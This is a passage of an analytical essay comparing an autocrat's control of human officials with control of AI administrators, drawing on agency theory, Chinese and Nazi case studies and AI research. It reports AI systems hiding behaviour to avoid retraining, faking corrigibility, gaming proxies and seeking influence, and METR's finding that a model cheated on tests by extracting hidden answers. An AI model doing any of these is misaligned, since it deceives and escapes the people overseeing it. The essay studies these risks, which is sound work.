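A ruler could reply that he can sanction a machine by having his engineers retrain or delete it. These measures work as punishments only if they deter misbehavior and don't just correct it afterward.

Deterrence has to influence an agent before he acts. Suppose a governor can steal 2,000 tonnes of grain a year and the ruler catches him one time in four. The threat of punishment deters him if 0.25 × *F* is more than 2,000, where *F* is how bad the punishment is for him, measured in tonnes of grain. *F* must therefore exceed 8,000, which is achievable for an autocrat who is willing to execute thieves. If an agent doesn't care about punishment, *F* is zero and no amount of inspection will deter it. *Governing AI Agents* quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who argue that a penalty deters a robot only if its cost is "encoded in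 the algorithm".

Retraining normally corrects a system by making the bad behaviour less likely, which produces a somewhat different agent. This works even if the new agent doesn't remember the punishment or fear another, and other systems learn nothing from its example unless engineers retrain them too. Deletion removes the agent entirely.

Correction can still serve a ruler well. Suppose an AI administrator misdirects 2,000 tonnes a year through some fault, and the ruler again has a one-in-four chance of noticing each year. On average he will notice in the fourth year, after losing 8,000 tonnes. If the retraining works, the loss stops for good. A governor's successor will feel the same temptation as the last man, so the ruler has to keep up the threat and the inspections indefinitely. For small, repeated faults, correction may well work better than deterrence. It's a poor defence against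 an act he can suffer only once, such as a coup, because he would have to survive the coup to correct anything.

Threats might deter a more advanced system. If it could foresee retraining and had goals that retraining would frustrate, it would have a reason to behave well, but also to hide any bad behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a robot that expects its designer to rewrite its reward and withholds information to prevent this. A machine that responded to a ruler's threats would therefore be much like a general who fears a purge, and would lose one of its main advantages over the general.

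Contract theory offers some ideas for this case, though Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call them speculative. An employer who discovers that the old contract specifies the wrong thing usually has to pay the worker to accept a new one, and designers might similarly have to "buy out" a system that resisted changes to its original goal. They might also build a system that is uncertain about its goal and therefore accepts correction. A system's willingness to ask for human input could even be a sign of alignment, since a misaligned system loses more when a human overrides it. An obvious way for a misaligned system to fake this sign would be to ask for guidance only when the answer made no difference to its goal.

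### What agency models predict about cleverer agents

If the two problems are similar enough, economists' findings about human agents should help estimate how much a principal loses to very capable machines. Robin Hanson, an economist, and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued about this in 2019.

Christiano described a gradual catastrophe in which AI systems become very good at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, and these measures drift away from what people want. Some systems would come to seek influence for its own sake and game whatever standard people apply, until humans could no longer recover control. Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that this scenario predicted enormous agency losses, and that the large literature on agency did not support it.

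According to Hanson, the literature finds that principal-agent problems get harder when agents can hide more of what they know and do, when results depend more on luck, when the parties are more impatient or averse to risk, and when agents can easily coordinate, but not that smarter agents are worse, other things being equal. Most of its models assume perfectly rational agents, and the losses in them are usually modest. He asked readers to imagine a twelve-year-old king or queen choosing people to run the kingdom. He wrote that it is far from obvious that the child does worse with abler advisers, and that anyone who thinks AI is radically different should have to show why.

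Christiano objected that the same models make the principal perfectly rational too. He argued that if the agent understands things the principal can't, the effect should resemble hidden information, which everyone agrees hurts the principal. In his version of the example, the child may suffer when the king next door gets much smarter advisers, because the child has to defer more and more to his own advisers to keep up. Hanson answered that only certain kinds of information cause trouble, such as information about an agent's effort and ability, and that the few models with less rational principals don't show huge extra rents. He asked for a concrete model that did.

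Stuart Armstrong, in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...*, gave historical examples of rulers who lost power to their agents. Edward V of England lost his throne, and probably his life, to his protector, Richard III. The Empress Dowager Cixi put the Guangxu Emperor of China under house arrest. Athitayawong became king of Ayutthaya at the age of ten, and his chief administrator deposed him after 36 days. Armstrong concluded that economists find modest losses from agency problems because they study settings in which strong institutions punish agents who go too far.

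One commenter replied that Armstrong's list of deposed children proves little without a comparison of how often advisers depose children and how often they depose adults. This is a fair objection to using the list as evidence that cleverer agents are worse, but it doesn't affect his point about institutions. Most agency models assume that a court will enforce the contract, and no court has authority over a king and his regent.

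The models have other limits. In the dredging example, the governor can only dredge or not dredge. Selling the province to a neighbouring king isn't an option, so the model can never predict it. An economist could add that option, but the disaster would then follow from the assumption, and the model wouldn't show how likely it was. The model also leaves out what the governor does with his rent. If he saves 1,000 tonnes a year and spends it on an army after ten years, the coup would matter more to the ruler than the lost tonnes, but it doesn't count as an agency rent.

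A small change in the models' assumptions can also overturn the result. Suppose dredging raises the chance of a good harvest from 40% to only 50%. The work is still worth doing, since it adds 2,000 tonnes to the average harvest for 1,000 tonnes of trouble. But the bonus must now be at least 10,000 tonnes, because 0.1 × *B* has to cover the 1,000, and the ruler would pay it in half of all years. He would spend an average of 5,000 tonnes a year to gain 2,000, so he should let the canals silt up. If changing one number in a simple model reverses the advice, findings about shopkeepers and fund managers are unlikely to carry over neatly to AI administrators. Models of the case that matters here, in which the agent reasons better than the principal, are especially rare.

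Hanson's argument therefore gives some reason not to assume that a cleverer agent is a worse one, but it is much less reassuring for an autocrat than for a company. A company can sue a dishonest manager or a careless software supplier, but a ruler who lost control of his army, or of the AI system that had replaced it, would have nobody to appeal to. In this respect, alignment resembles an autocrat's problem with his officials more than an employer's problem with his staff.

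A ruler is in much the same position with an AI as with his officials, since he depends on an agent whose aims he can neither fully state nor see. But this similarity is a poor guide to what he should do about the problem.

| Feature | Human official | AI administrator | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of divergence | Has preferences of his own, which the ruler takes as given | Training instils the ruler's goal imperfectly | Changed |
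| Gaps in instructions | No contract covers every case | No reward function covers every case | Same |
| Participation | Must prefer the post or be unable to leave | Has no alternatives to weigh, though its supplier may refuse to serve | Absent |
| Incentives | Responds to pay, promotion and fear | Responds to none of these unless training makes it do so | Absent |
| Monitoring | Can hide much of what he does and bribe inspectors | Leaves full logs, but makes too many decisions for people to check | Changed |
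| Dismissal | May conspire if he expects it | Is simple to switch off, unless the government depends on it or it resists | Changed |
| Replacement | Gives way to a successor with unknown preferences and the same temptations | Gives way to a retrained version, which may keep the fault | Changed |

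## Stating the ruler's goals: targets, proxies and trade-offs

A ruler can order a governor to keep the province stable, but he can't measure stability directly, because it depends partly on what people would do in circumstances that haven't arisen, such as a doubling of the price of bread. Before the ruler can reward a governor for stability, or his engineers can train an AI administrator to produce it, someone has to choose a proxy. The number of reported protests is an obvious choice, but it falls when people are frightened or local officials stop reporting, as well as when people are content. According to *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Beijing judges local officials by stability goals, which gives them strong reasons to head off protests and petitions and to game the figures.

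### Strong rewards for part of the job

A poor proxy does more damage when the ruler attaches a large reward to it. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explained why with the example of paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. The tests measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking. A teacher with a large bonus at stake will put more effort into basic skills, taking some of it from the rest of their teaching.

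Suppose the ruler can measure the governor's grain deliveries but not how well he keeps the villagers' goodwill. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the best reward for each unit of measured performance is

α = (*B*₁ − *B*₂ × *C*₁₂ / *C*₂₂) / [1 + *r*σ² × (*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂² / *C*₂₂)].

*B*₁ and *B*₂ are what the ruler gains from a little more effort on deliveries and on goodwill. *C*₁₁ and *C*₂₂ are how quickly each task becomes more burdensome as the governor does more of it, and *C*₁₂ is how much work on one task adds to the burden of the other. The governor's dislike of risk is *r*, and the amount of luck in the measurement is σ². The denominator lowers the reward when the measurement involves luck and the governor dislikes risk. If he doesn't mind risk, *r* is zero and the formula simplifies to *B*₁ − *B*₂ × *C*₁₂ / *C*₂₂.

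Let *B*₁ be 10 and *B*₂ be 12. If the two tasks don't compete for the governor's effort, *C*₁₂ is zero and the ruler should pay the full 10. If *C*₁₂ is half of *C*₂₂, the best reward drops to 10 − 6 = 4. If goodwill is also worth 24 to the ruler instead of 12, the formula gives −2, so he should fine the governor for delivering grain. A governor can usually deliver less without extra effort, so in practice the ruler would do best to offer no reward for grain, even if he could weigh it perfectly.

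Paying a governor nothing for results works only if the governor will do some of the job anyway. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people don't mind working up to a point, and will divide that much effort among tasks as the principal asks. They also suggest splitting the work, so that one person does the tasks that are easy to measure and is strongly rewarded for results, while another does the rest. The ruler could pay a grain collector by the tonne and a magistrate a flat salary.

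A flat salary has no obvious equivalent for a machine that learns only from a score, because without a score it learns nothing. If the engineers score deliveries, the machine has no separate inclination to be kind to villagers. Today's language models are closer to the salaried magistrate, because they learn from a great deal of human writing before anyone scores them on a task.

### A county without electricity

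In the summer of 2010, Anping, a county in northern China, began cutting off electricity to homes, factories and public buildings for 22 hours in every three days. Watts reported in *Chinese County Resorts to Blackouts in Pursuit of Energy Efficiency* that the county was trying to meet a national target. China had promised to reduce its energy intensity, the energy it uses per unit of economic output, by 20% over the five years to 2010. It had achieved a 14.4% cut by the end of 2009, but then a building boom pushed energy intensity back up. According to AP's *China Blackouts Factories, Villages To Meet Energy Targets*, Beijing responded by sending inspectors to 18 provinces and regions.

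The blackouts affected at least two hospitals and a set of traffic lights. China Daily (2010), a state-run newspaper, cited local media reports that the county's leading hospital had to close every four days. One woman told Watts that her shop was selling a lot of diesel generators. AP noted that one wire factory bought its own generator, which may have been dirtier and less efficient than the grid. If so, the county was also working against the purpose of the target.

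Anping's deputy head admitted that the plan was simple-minded and poorly thought through. But Yang Ailun of Greenpeace China told AP that local governments were more or less blackmailing Beijing by passing the pressure of an impossible order on to ordinary people. If she was right, the officials knew that Beijing didn't want hospitals without power, and a clearer statement of the goal wouldn't have helped much.

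After a media outcry and criticism from the central government, the county soon restored the power and apologised. The problem probably would not have shown up in the energy figures alone. Industrial Distribution, a trade publication, later reported that China had improved its energy efficiency by 20% in five years, exactly as planned.

### When an incomplete goal ends in harm

An AI administrator might pursue an incomplete goal for much longer than Anping's officials did. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a machine that keeps changing the world to score higher on a proxy that covers only some of what its principal cares about. Their example is a content recommendation system, but the model also fits the grain province.

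Suppose the ruler cares equally about grain, public order, canals and the villagers' goodwill, and his total benefit is the sum of the four. Resources are limited, so the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example. The engineers score the AI administrator only on grain and order, which start out low.

| Stage | Grain and order (each) | Canals and goodwill (each) | Machine's score | Ruler's benefit |
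|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Early | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Late | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The ruler's benefit rises at first because the province was short of grain and order. Later it falls, while the score keeps rising. The last step adds about 0.1 to the score and reduces his benefit by almost 2. If he looks only at the score, he will think his new administrator has done well every year.

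In this example, the loss stops because canals and goodwill can't fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be as large as one likes under conditions that amount to the following:

- The proxy leaves out at least one thing the principal cares about.
- Resources are limited, so getting ever more of one thing eventually means having less of another.
- Such trades stop being worthwhile at some point, for instance because each extra tonne of grain matters less than the last.
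- Something that the proxy omits can fall far enough to outweigh every gain.
- The machine goes on optimizing the same proxy indefinitely.

These conditions are fairly ordinary except for the last, because real administrators run out of time or budget and rulers change their orders. The theorem is therefore better evidence of which way an unattended system drifts than of how much damage it would do in a given year.

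Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show two ways to avoid the harm. The machine could hold everything outside the proxy constant, though it is hard to build a system that leaves alone a long list of things nobody has named. The principal could also revise the proxy regularly, each time naming whatever he now cares about most. This works if the machine doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for the principal to react, and lets him change its goal. The provincial government above Anping revised its proxy in this way when it ordered that all homes must have power.

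However, a ruler can revise the proxy in time only if he can see what is happening to the things he left out. The principal in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model can see the whole state of the world at each step. Rulers could not, and this caused most of their trouble with governors.

### A model that cheated on its tests

Before a ruler appoints a machine, a bad proxy can also mislead him about how capable it is. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR usually reports a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The tests consist of software tasks, and a high score is a proxy for the ability to do long pieces of real work.

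GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on the tests more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same basic set-up. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods the task disallows. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. On others, it used tricks in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

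| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | none given |

METR doesn't consider any of these estimates robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* equates 270 hours to nearly seven weeks of full-time work and 11.3 hours to about a day and a half. A ruler who trusted the raw scores could put the model in charge of projects many times longer than it can complete without cheating.

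People do this too. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who in 1989 gave her pupils the answers to a state test to improve her own rating. The teacher presumably knew what the test was for, but it's less clear what to conclude about the model. METR thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often models cheat, so some of the cheating may reflect unclear rules. But where the task itself had ruled out the method, the model violated a specification that wasn't missing anything relevant.

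### How many wrongful arrests to catch one plotter

Some goals conflict even when the ruler has stated them all. Suppose he wants to catch plotters but avoid arresting loyal subjects, since arrest may make them less loyal. His province has 1,000,000 residents, of whom 100 are plotters. His AI administrator runs a detector that catches 90% of plotters and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It flags 90 plotters and 9,999 other people, so fewer than one in a hundred of those flagged is a plotter.

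The engineers can raise the detector's threshold, which is the level of suspicion at which it flags someone. Suppose a stricter setting catches 60 plotters and flags 1,000 others. The looser setting then catches 30 more plotters at the price of about 9,000 more wrongful arrests, or 300 for each extra plotter. Whether this is a good bargain depends on *V*, the number of wrongful arrests the ruler would accept to catch one more plotter. If *p* is the probability that a particular resident is a plotter, the ruler gains by arresting him when

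*p* × *V* > 1 − *p*, which means *p* > 1/(1 + *V*).

With *V* at 300, the ruler should arrest anyone whose chance of being a plotter is better than 1 in 301. With *V* at 10, the chance has to be better than 1 in 11.

A police chief makes this trade-off without naming a number. He stops making arrests when the cells are full, when a well-connected family complains, or when a crowd gathers outside the station. An AI administrator needs the exchange rate either as a threshold that somebody sets or as a pattern that it learns from examples. If the engineers train it on past arrests, it will learn the police chief's exchange rate, which may differ from the ruler's, and it may also learn to avoid arresting the chief's relatives.

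In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian call the choice of threshold "the autocrat's calibration dilemma". They argue that better AI will never remove it, because real threats are rare, citizens change their behaviour to avoid detection, and officials distort the data.

The rarity of plotters doesn't seem enough to support such a strong claim. If the engineers cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01%, the detector would flag 90 plotters and about 100 others. The trade-off would still exist, but few autocrats would worry about it. The argument depends more on whether adaptation and bad data keep the error rate high.

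A threshold also gives power to the people who can change or override it. During the pandemic, China's health code system assigned residents a green, yellow or red status that could determine whether they could travel. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that in 2022 officials in Henan province reportedly turned some bank depositors' codes red to stop them travelling to a protest about their frozen savings. A ruler who hands decisions to such a system therefore still has to worry about which officials have access to its settings.

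### What frightened people reveal

The detector's error rates hold only if people are reasonably honest, and repression gives them reasons to be less so. Suppose 200,000 residents of the province are angry with the ruler and half of them complain online, so the AI administrator counts 100,000 complaints. After a wave of arrests, only one angry resident in twenty still dares to complain, and the count drops to 10,000 even if nobody has changed their mind. If the engineers score the system on reducing complaints, the arrests will count as a success, and further training will make the system more likely to order them.

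The political scientist Eddie Yang called a version of this problem the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma" in an abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?*. The more a regime represses people, the less useful information their behaviour contains, and the worse an AI system trained on it performs. Accuracy falls further in a crisis, when people start to reveal what they really think.

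*Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Farrell, 2023) describes a test by Yang, who scored 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, with a model that a Chinese company used to judge political sensitivity. Adding more censored posts to the training data barely improved the model's accuracy, but adding posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter, where the state doesn't censor them, improved it significantly.

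Farrell had argued more broadly in *Foreign Affairs* in 2022, with Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace, that autocracies struggle to produce good data because officials falsify figures that their careers depend on. Models trained on that data would reproduce the errors, and a regime that punishes open criticism would be slow to discover them. Farrell later called these "plausibility claims", and he considers Yang's study the more serious evidence. That study directly tests only censorship, however, which is a narrower task than running a province.

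Foreign data only partly solve the ruler's problem. Law (2026) points out in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* that people inside China use homophones, puns and coded references that rarely appear on foreign platforms, and that China's censors still rely on human reviewers to judge ambiguous posts. Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist, hopes this weakness lasts. He advises Chinese users of Western platforms to write plainly so that the regime can't collect more examples of coded language.

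One commenter on Farrell's post objected that the Chinese regime has held power since 1949 and can manage with informants and reports from local officials. This is a reasonable reply to the idea that bad data will bring a regime down. It applies less well to a ruler who plans to replace those officials with AI, because he would be giving up the sources the commenter thinks he can rely on.

Fear also affects some measurements far more than others. A satellite can photograph a wheat field whether or not the farmers are afraid, so an AI administrator might well get better harvest figures than the governor sent, but it would have more trouble finding out whether the villagers are about to revolt.

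### Models that guess what the ruler means

The ruler's engineers could reply that the worst proxy failures come from an older kind of AI system, which learned by trial and error from a numerical reward and had no other information about what its designers wanted. *Governing AI Agents* quotes a 2022 study by Alexander Pan and colleagues, which found that more capable systems of this kind often earned a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward. A modern language model, by contrast, can usually explain why a ruler who asks for grain doesn't want the seed grain taken too.

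*When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026), which tested models on a building task with incomplete instructions, supports this reply. When the speaker left out details that a sensible listener could fill in, a GPT model filled them in as intended 98% of the time, a Claude model 92.4% and a Gemini model 88.8%. The models did less well with a speaker who meant only what she literally said. They still leaned towards the interpretation that seemed plausible in context, and some of their actions became erratic.

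Models have more difficulty when the missing requirement is one the user doesn't know about. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, give the example of an online shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner asks an AI agent to make the checkout retry the payment. The shop's records show that most of the timed-out payments went through, so an agent that does as it is told will charge customers twice.

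Liu and colleagues built 64 software and research tasks of this kind, in which the agent could discover every unstated requirement by investigating. The success rates of eight leading models were between 53 (GPT-5.6 Sol) and 67 percentage points lower than with full instructions. Prompting the models to treat the instruction as evidence of what the user needed, rather than the whole specification, raised their scores by 16 to 34 points over literal obedience, but a large gap remained. Most failures came from poor use of the available evidence. The instructions never covered more than two of a task's five requirements, so the results probably exaggerate how often models fail at everyday work. They may apply better to government, where a ruler often gives orders about places he has never seen.

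Agents don't always take more care when a mistake would do more damage. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) gave five widely used agent set-ups vague instructions for managing software systems. The agents acted on the wrong target mainly when the instructions left the target ambiguous, and signs of how far the damage could spread only weakly affected their behaviour. An agent can also complete its task while ignoring a limit that the user took for granted. For this reason, *AM-Bench* (2026), which also tests agents with incomplete instructions, distinguishes finishing the job from respecting the intended constraints.

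A model that was better at guessing what a ruler wants would still avoid many of the crudest mistakes. It would probably not have switched off a hospital to meet Beijing's energy target, if it acted on what it understood. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating is a reason to doubt that models always do, and good behaviour in tests may not carry over to new situations. Even a model that understood the ruler perfectly could not recover information that villagers had stopped sharing out of fear.

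A model also can't infer a preference that the ruler has never formed. He may not know whether he would accept 10 wrongful arrests or 300 to catch one more plotter, because his police chief has never made him decide. The engineers can ask him for a number, but he may refuse to give one, since some rulers keep their orders vague on purpose.

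## Deliberately vague orders and machines that must act on them

A ruler may refuse to say how many wrongful arrests he would accept because, once he names a figure, his police chief can use it to excuse wrongful arrests and his enemies can quote it against him. Strategic ambiguity is the deliberate use of vague orders for this kind of advantage.

A deliberately vague order can have the same wording as a badly drafted one. Suppose the ruler tells the governor of the grain province to send "the surplus" and doesn't say whether seed grain counts. If this was an oversight, he will be glad when the governor asks. But he may want the governor to send the seed grain and take the blame for the famine, in which case he won't answer and will think less of the governor for asking. Engineers can repair a badly drafted order by finding out what the ruler meant, but this doesn't work for strategic ambiguity,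 because a clear order would be worth less to him.

A ruler can use vague orders to leave room for local adaptation, deny responsibility, make his subordinates compete to please him, and frighten people into censoring themselves. Each of these uses depends on something different about the subordinate, so some could fail with an AI administrator while others still work.

### Room to experiment

To measure how often China's leaders are vague, the political scientist Yuen Yuen Ang classified 4,923 directives that the State Council and the Communist Party's Central Office issued between 1978 and 2017. She used a list of 184 telltale words and an algorithm that set the cut-offs. She calls directives grey if they are ambiguous or encourage experiment, black if they clearly endorse something, and red if they clearly forbid something. Grey directives made up 23%, black 20% and red 14%, and the rest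 were mostly routine notices. Clear directives, at 34%, therefore outnumbered grey ones, despite Beijing's reputation for vagueness.

In 1979, a grey directive on rural collective enterprises neither endorsed nor banned them, but urged local governments to find solutions that suited local conditions. Some officials cautiously tried such enterprises, which succeeded to the leadership's surprise. A black directive endorsed them in 1984, and their number jumped. A red directive in 2011 capped the country's annual water use at 670 billion cubic metres, enforced by quotas and punishments. Excluding routine notices, the share of directives that were grey was highest, at 59%, for new industries, which the leaders knew least about.

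This use of vagueness could still work if AI replaced human administrators, and might even work better. Ang observes that under Xi Jinping's anti-corruption campaign, many officials preferred doing nothing to taking a risk, even when Beijing urged them to experiment. An AI administrator has no career to protect, so it would lack that reason for doing nothing. Her classification also suggests that software could learn to recognise which kind of order it has received.

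Local experiments are useful because different officials try different things, but thirty copies of one model, given the same vague order, may all try nearly the same thing unless engineers build in variety. The ruler would also have to set limits, as the 1979 directive did when it required enterprises to respect socialist principles.

### Orders a ruler can disown

Vague laws let a ruler punish someone for one reason and give another. Perry Link (2002), in ChinaFile's *The Anaconda in the Chandelier*, describes a Chinese rule against collecting "internal" materials, some of which are sold in bookshops. Many scholars collect them, so the authorities can arrest whichever scholar they like and claim to be enforcing the law.

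A ruler may also want to hide that he gave an order at all. In *Working towards the Fuhrer*, the historian Ian Kershaw (1993) describes how Hitler authorised the killing of mentally ill and disabled people in Germany, a programme that had killed more than 70,000 people by mid-1941. Hitler expressly ruled out a law or decree. But even human subordinates sometimes need something in writing, and when the programme needed written authorisation, he supplied a few typed lines on his private headed paper.

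A ruler can hint to a governor over dinner without leaving a record, but a hint reaches an AI administrator only as an input, which its logs will normally keep along with whatever it did next. He could have the logs deleted, but they are also his best means of checking the machine. Without them he couldn't tell whether a massacre followed from his hint, a fault or an engineer's tampering. A ruler who owns the servers and controls the courts may not care about the record, but one who rents his AI from a foreign company probably should, because the company may be able to read it.

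The ruler could instead hint to an aide what he wants, and the aide would type the explicit order. This keeps the ruler's name out of the logs, but he again has to rely on a henchman who knows a great deal.

Deniability also requires someone to blame. A ruler can dismiss a governor for exceeding his orders and keep the others. He can blame a machine too, and people may well believe him, since machines make terrible mistakes. But if he has to switch the system off to make the story convincing, he loses the administrator of every province that uses it. He will also find it harder to disown a system he has spent years praising.

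The pretext that Link describes is easier to keep, because the rule against internal materials can stay vague on paper while an AI system chooses whom to arrest. But the real criterion for arrest must then exist as a setting, an instruction or a set of training examples, which somebody could leak.

### Competing to guess what the leader wants

In February 1934 Werner Willikens, a Nazi state secretary, told agriculture officials from all over Germany that Hitler could hardly order from above everything he intended to achieve. His audience already knew this, according to the London Review of Books' *Hopping in His Matchbox*. Willikens complained that too many people waited for instructions when their duty was to "work towards the Führer" along the lines he would wish. He said that those who guessed Hitler's wishes correctly could one day expect sudden legal confirmation of their work.

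Kershaw uses the phrase to explain how Nazi policy became steadily more extreme without a constant stream of orders from Hitler. In annexed Poland, Hitler asked his provincial chiefs only to report after ten years that their territories were completely German. Two of them, Albert Forster and Arthur Greiser, then competed to report it first. In May 1942 Greiser proposed killing 35,000 Poles who had incurable tuberculosis. Other officials objected and thought they needed to consult Hitler. Greiser replied that he didn't believe they needed to ask Hitler again, since Hitler had already told him to use his own judgement about the Jews.

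It's less clear that Hitler was vague on purpose. Kershaw finds no systematic policy of divide and rule. He attributes the disorder partly to Hitler's lack of interest in administrative detail, and partly to the need to protect his image of infallibility, which made it hard for him to take sides in a dispute. A leader can benefit from vague orders even if he didn't make them vague on purpose, and subordinates can't always tell whether he did.

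This use depends heavily on ambition. Greiser wanted Hitler's favour, while a copy of an AI system in one province gains nothing by outdoing a copy in the next. If the ruler wants initiative from his machines, he will have to ask for it, and probably say how much. He might welcome this change if he hopes to hand power to his son, since Kershaw argues that the competition produced a jumble of rival agencies and helped make the regime incapable of lasting.

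However, the engineer who sets the machine's threshold for arrest and the minister who writes its instructions still have careers to advance, and they can work towards the ruler as eagerly as any provincial chief. Two ministries that choose their own settings could compete to be harsher even if every machine did exactly what its operators told it.

### Limits that nobody will draw

Link compares Chinese censorship to a giant anaconda coiled in a chandelier. The snake rarely moves, but everyone beneath it adjusts what they do. He contrasts this with the Soviet Union, which published handbooks of forbidden phrases. A clear ban works well against one specific kind of behaviour, but when people don't know why the state arrested a colleague, the reason could have been almost anything, including something they do too.

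*Pressing Back* (Hassid 2010) calls this a "regime of uncertainty" and studies its effect on journalists. Chinese censors mostly acted after publication, sometimes weeks or months later, and changed their standards without notice. At the time, 30 of more than 173,000 journalists were in jail, or about 0.017%. *Amplifying Silence* (Stern and Hassid 2012) asks what keeps Chinese journalists and lawyers in line when far fewer than 1% of them face punishment, imprisonment or violence. Part of the answer is the "control parable", a cautionary tale that colleagues tell to make sense of a seemingly random punishment, often by blaming the victim.

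A little arithmetic shows how so few arrests could silence so many people. Suppose a journalist thinks jail would be 1,000 times as bad as publishing a story would be good. She will drop the story if

*q* × 1,000 > 1, which means *q* > 0.1%,

where *q* is the chance she gives of going to jail for it. The average risk is far below this, so if she thought herself an average case she would publish. But she only has to believe that this story is about six times as risky as average to drop it. If the state published its limits, she would know which stories were safe and would print all of those.

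Hassid thinks the uncertainty is probably deliberate, though he can't prove it because nobody has studied the censors' decisions from inside. A former editor told him that a senior official had opposed a national media law because journalists would then "know everything". Taiwan's authoritarian government instead relied on formal legal procedures in the 1970s and 1980s. One publisher there obtained three licences so that he could keep publishing under another whenever the government suspended one.

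This use of vagueness can work even if the AI administrator feels no fear, because it relies on the fear of citizens. But automating the censor may make the limit easier to find. Suppose a user has 100 versions of a complaint, ranked from mildest to harshest, and the system immediately deletes everything beyond a fixed point. He posts the middle version, sees whether it survives, and halves the range each time. Seven posts are enough to find the point, because 2⁷ is 128. With a stolen copy of the model, he could run the same test without posting anything, which would give him something close to a Soviet censor's handbook.

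The engineers can make the censor's threshold harder to find by moving it at random or delaying the punishment, as human censors did. Machines can randomize very well, but the ruler would then have to accept that his censor sometimes deletes praise and lets an insult through.

Vague limits would restrain AI administrators less than they restrain people. A provincial newspaper editor who doesn't know exactly what is forbidden avoids even things that may be allowed. An AI that hasn't learned this caution may do anything not explicitly prohibited, so the ruler must either write down the limits he preferred to leave unsaid or have engineers train the AI to be cautious.

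### A constitution nobody is meant to believe

Official doublespeak differs from a vague order because the text is clear, but everyone knows that the state doesn't follow it. Russia's constitution guarantees freedom of speech and bans censorship, but few Russians would rely on either promise. Harari imagines a chatbot whose engineers have told it to respect Russian law and values. It reads the constitution, takes the promise of free speech literally, and criticises the government for breaking it. A Russian official would notice the same contradiction but would know not to mention it.

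The example describes well what might happen if engineers gave a model only the constitution, but in practice they would also give it examples. Officials learn the real rules by watching what happens to people rather than by reading a document, and a model can learn from records of what happened. The censorship model that Eddie Yang tested had learned from examples, and it hadn't concluded that censorship was illegal.

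Engineers could do the same with Harari's chatbot, without ever writing "ignore the constitution", by training it on several thousand questions about free speech, each with an answer the government likes. It is harder to make the model follow the unwritten rule without revealing it, because citizens can ask the same question in many different ways and could share a screenshot of a single careless answer.

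Link points out that China's constitution grants freedom of speech, assembly and the press, but its preamble makes Communist Party rule inviolable. He thinks the gap between the two provisions gives leaders immense room to act arbitrarily while claiming to follow the law. A model could accurately quote the preamble whenever someone asked about free speech.

Doublespeak therefore seems more likely to make machine administrators harder for a ruler to use than to stop him from using them. He might not notice at first that a machine trained to conceal the truth from citizens may also learn to conceal it from him. He is relying on training to prevent this.

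### "Resolve the petitioners before the congress"

Suppose 400 people from a province plan to travel to the capital with complaints against local officials. A party congress opens there in a month, and the ruler orders provincial officials to "resolve the petitioners before the congress." He could mean that they should settle the complaints, keep the petitioners at home for a few weeks, or lock them up. ChinaFile's *How to Deal with the Chinese Police* lists petitioners among the usual targets of "stability maintenance" in China, and thugs for hire among those who carry it out. An experienced police chief would probably know what to do without further instructions.

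An AI administrator could guess what the ruler wants. If it has learned from police records, it may well guess that it should stop the petitioners from travelling and have local police confiscate their train tickets. If the ruler wanted this, he gets a quiet congress without having asked for anything specific, but the log now contains his six words followed by the machine's orders to the police. If he had planned to announce a new policy of mercy at the congress, he now has to deal with 400 angry people and embarrassing videos.

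It could instead ask what he means. This prevents a wrong guess, but the question "Should I detain them?" is itself a record, and so is any answer. Refusing to answer isn't much better, since he will have known that detention was a possibility. Let *g* be the chance that the machine guesses correctly, *W* the cost to the ruler of a wrong guess, and *K* the cost to him of receiving the question. He gains from being asked only when

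(1 − *g*) × *W* > *K*.

If the machine guesses correctly 80% of the time and he would lose 100 from a wrong guess, he prefers to be asked as long as he loses less than 20 from the question. For a badly drafted order about canals, that loss, *K*, is a minute of his time. For the petitioners, it may be most of what the vagueness was protecting. Greiser spared Hitler that loss by refusing to consult him a second time, whatever Greiser's motives were.

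The most literal reading of the order would be to resolve the petitions. The machine could reject all 400 in an afternoon and mark them closed, but the petitioners would then go straight to the capital. It could also investigate them properly, find that many were justified, and order local officials to pay. That would follow the ruler's order, but the settlement would be expensive, officials across the province would feel he had betrayed them, and he might face 4,000 petitioners the next year.

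A ruler can prepare a system in advance to interpret an order with three possible readings. He could have engineers train it on how officials handled the last five congresses, so that it guesses his meaning as the police chief would. The order itself stays vague, but the training examples show what he meant.

### What models do with incomplete orders

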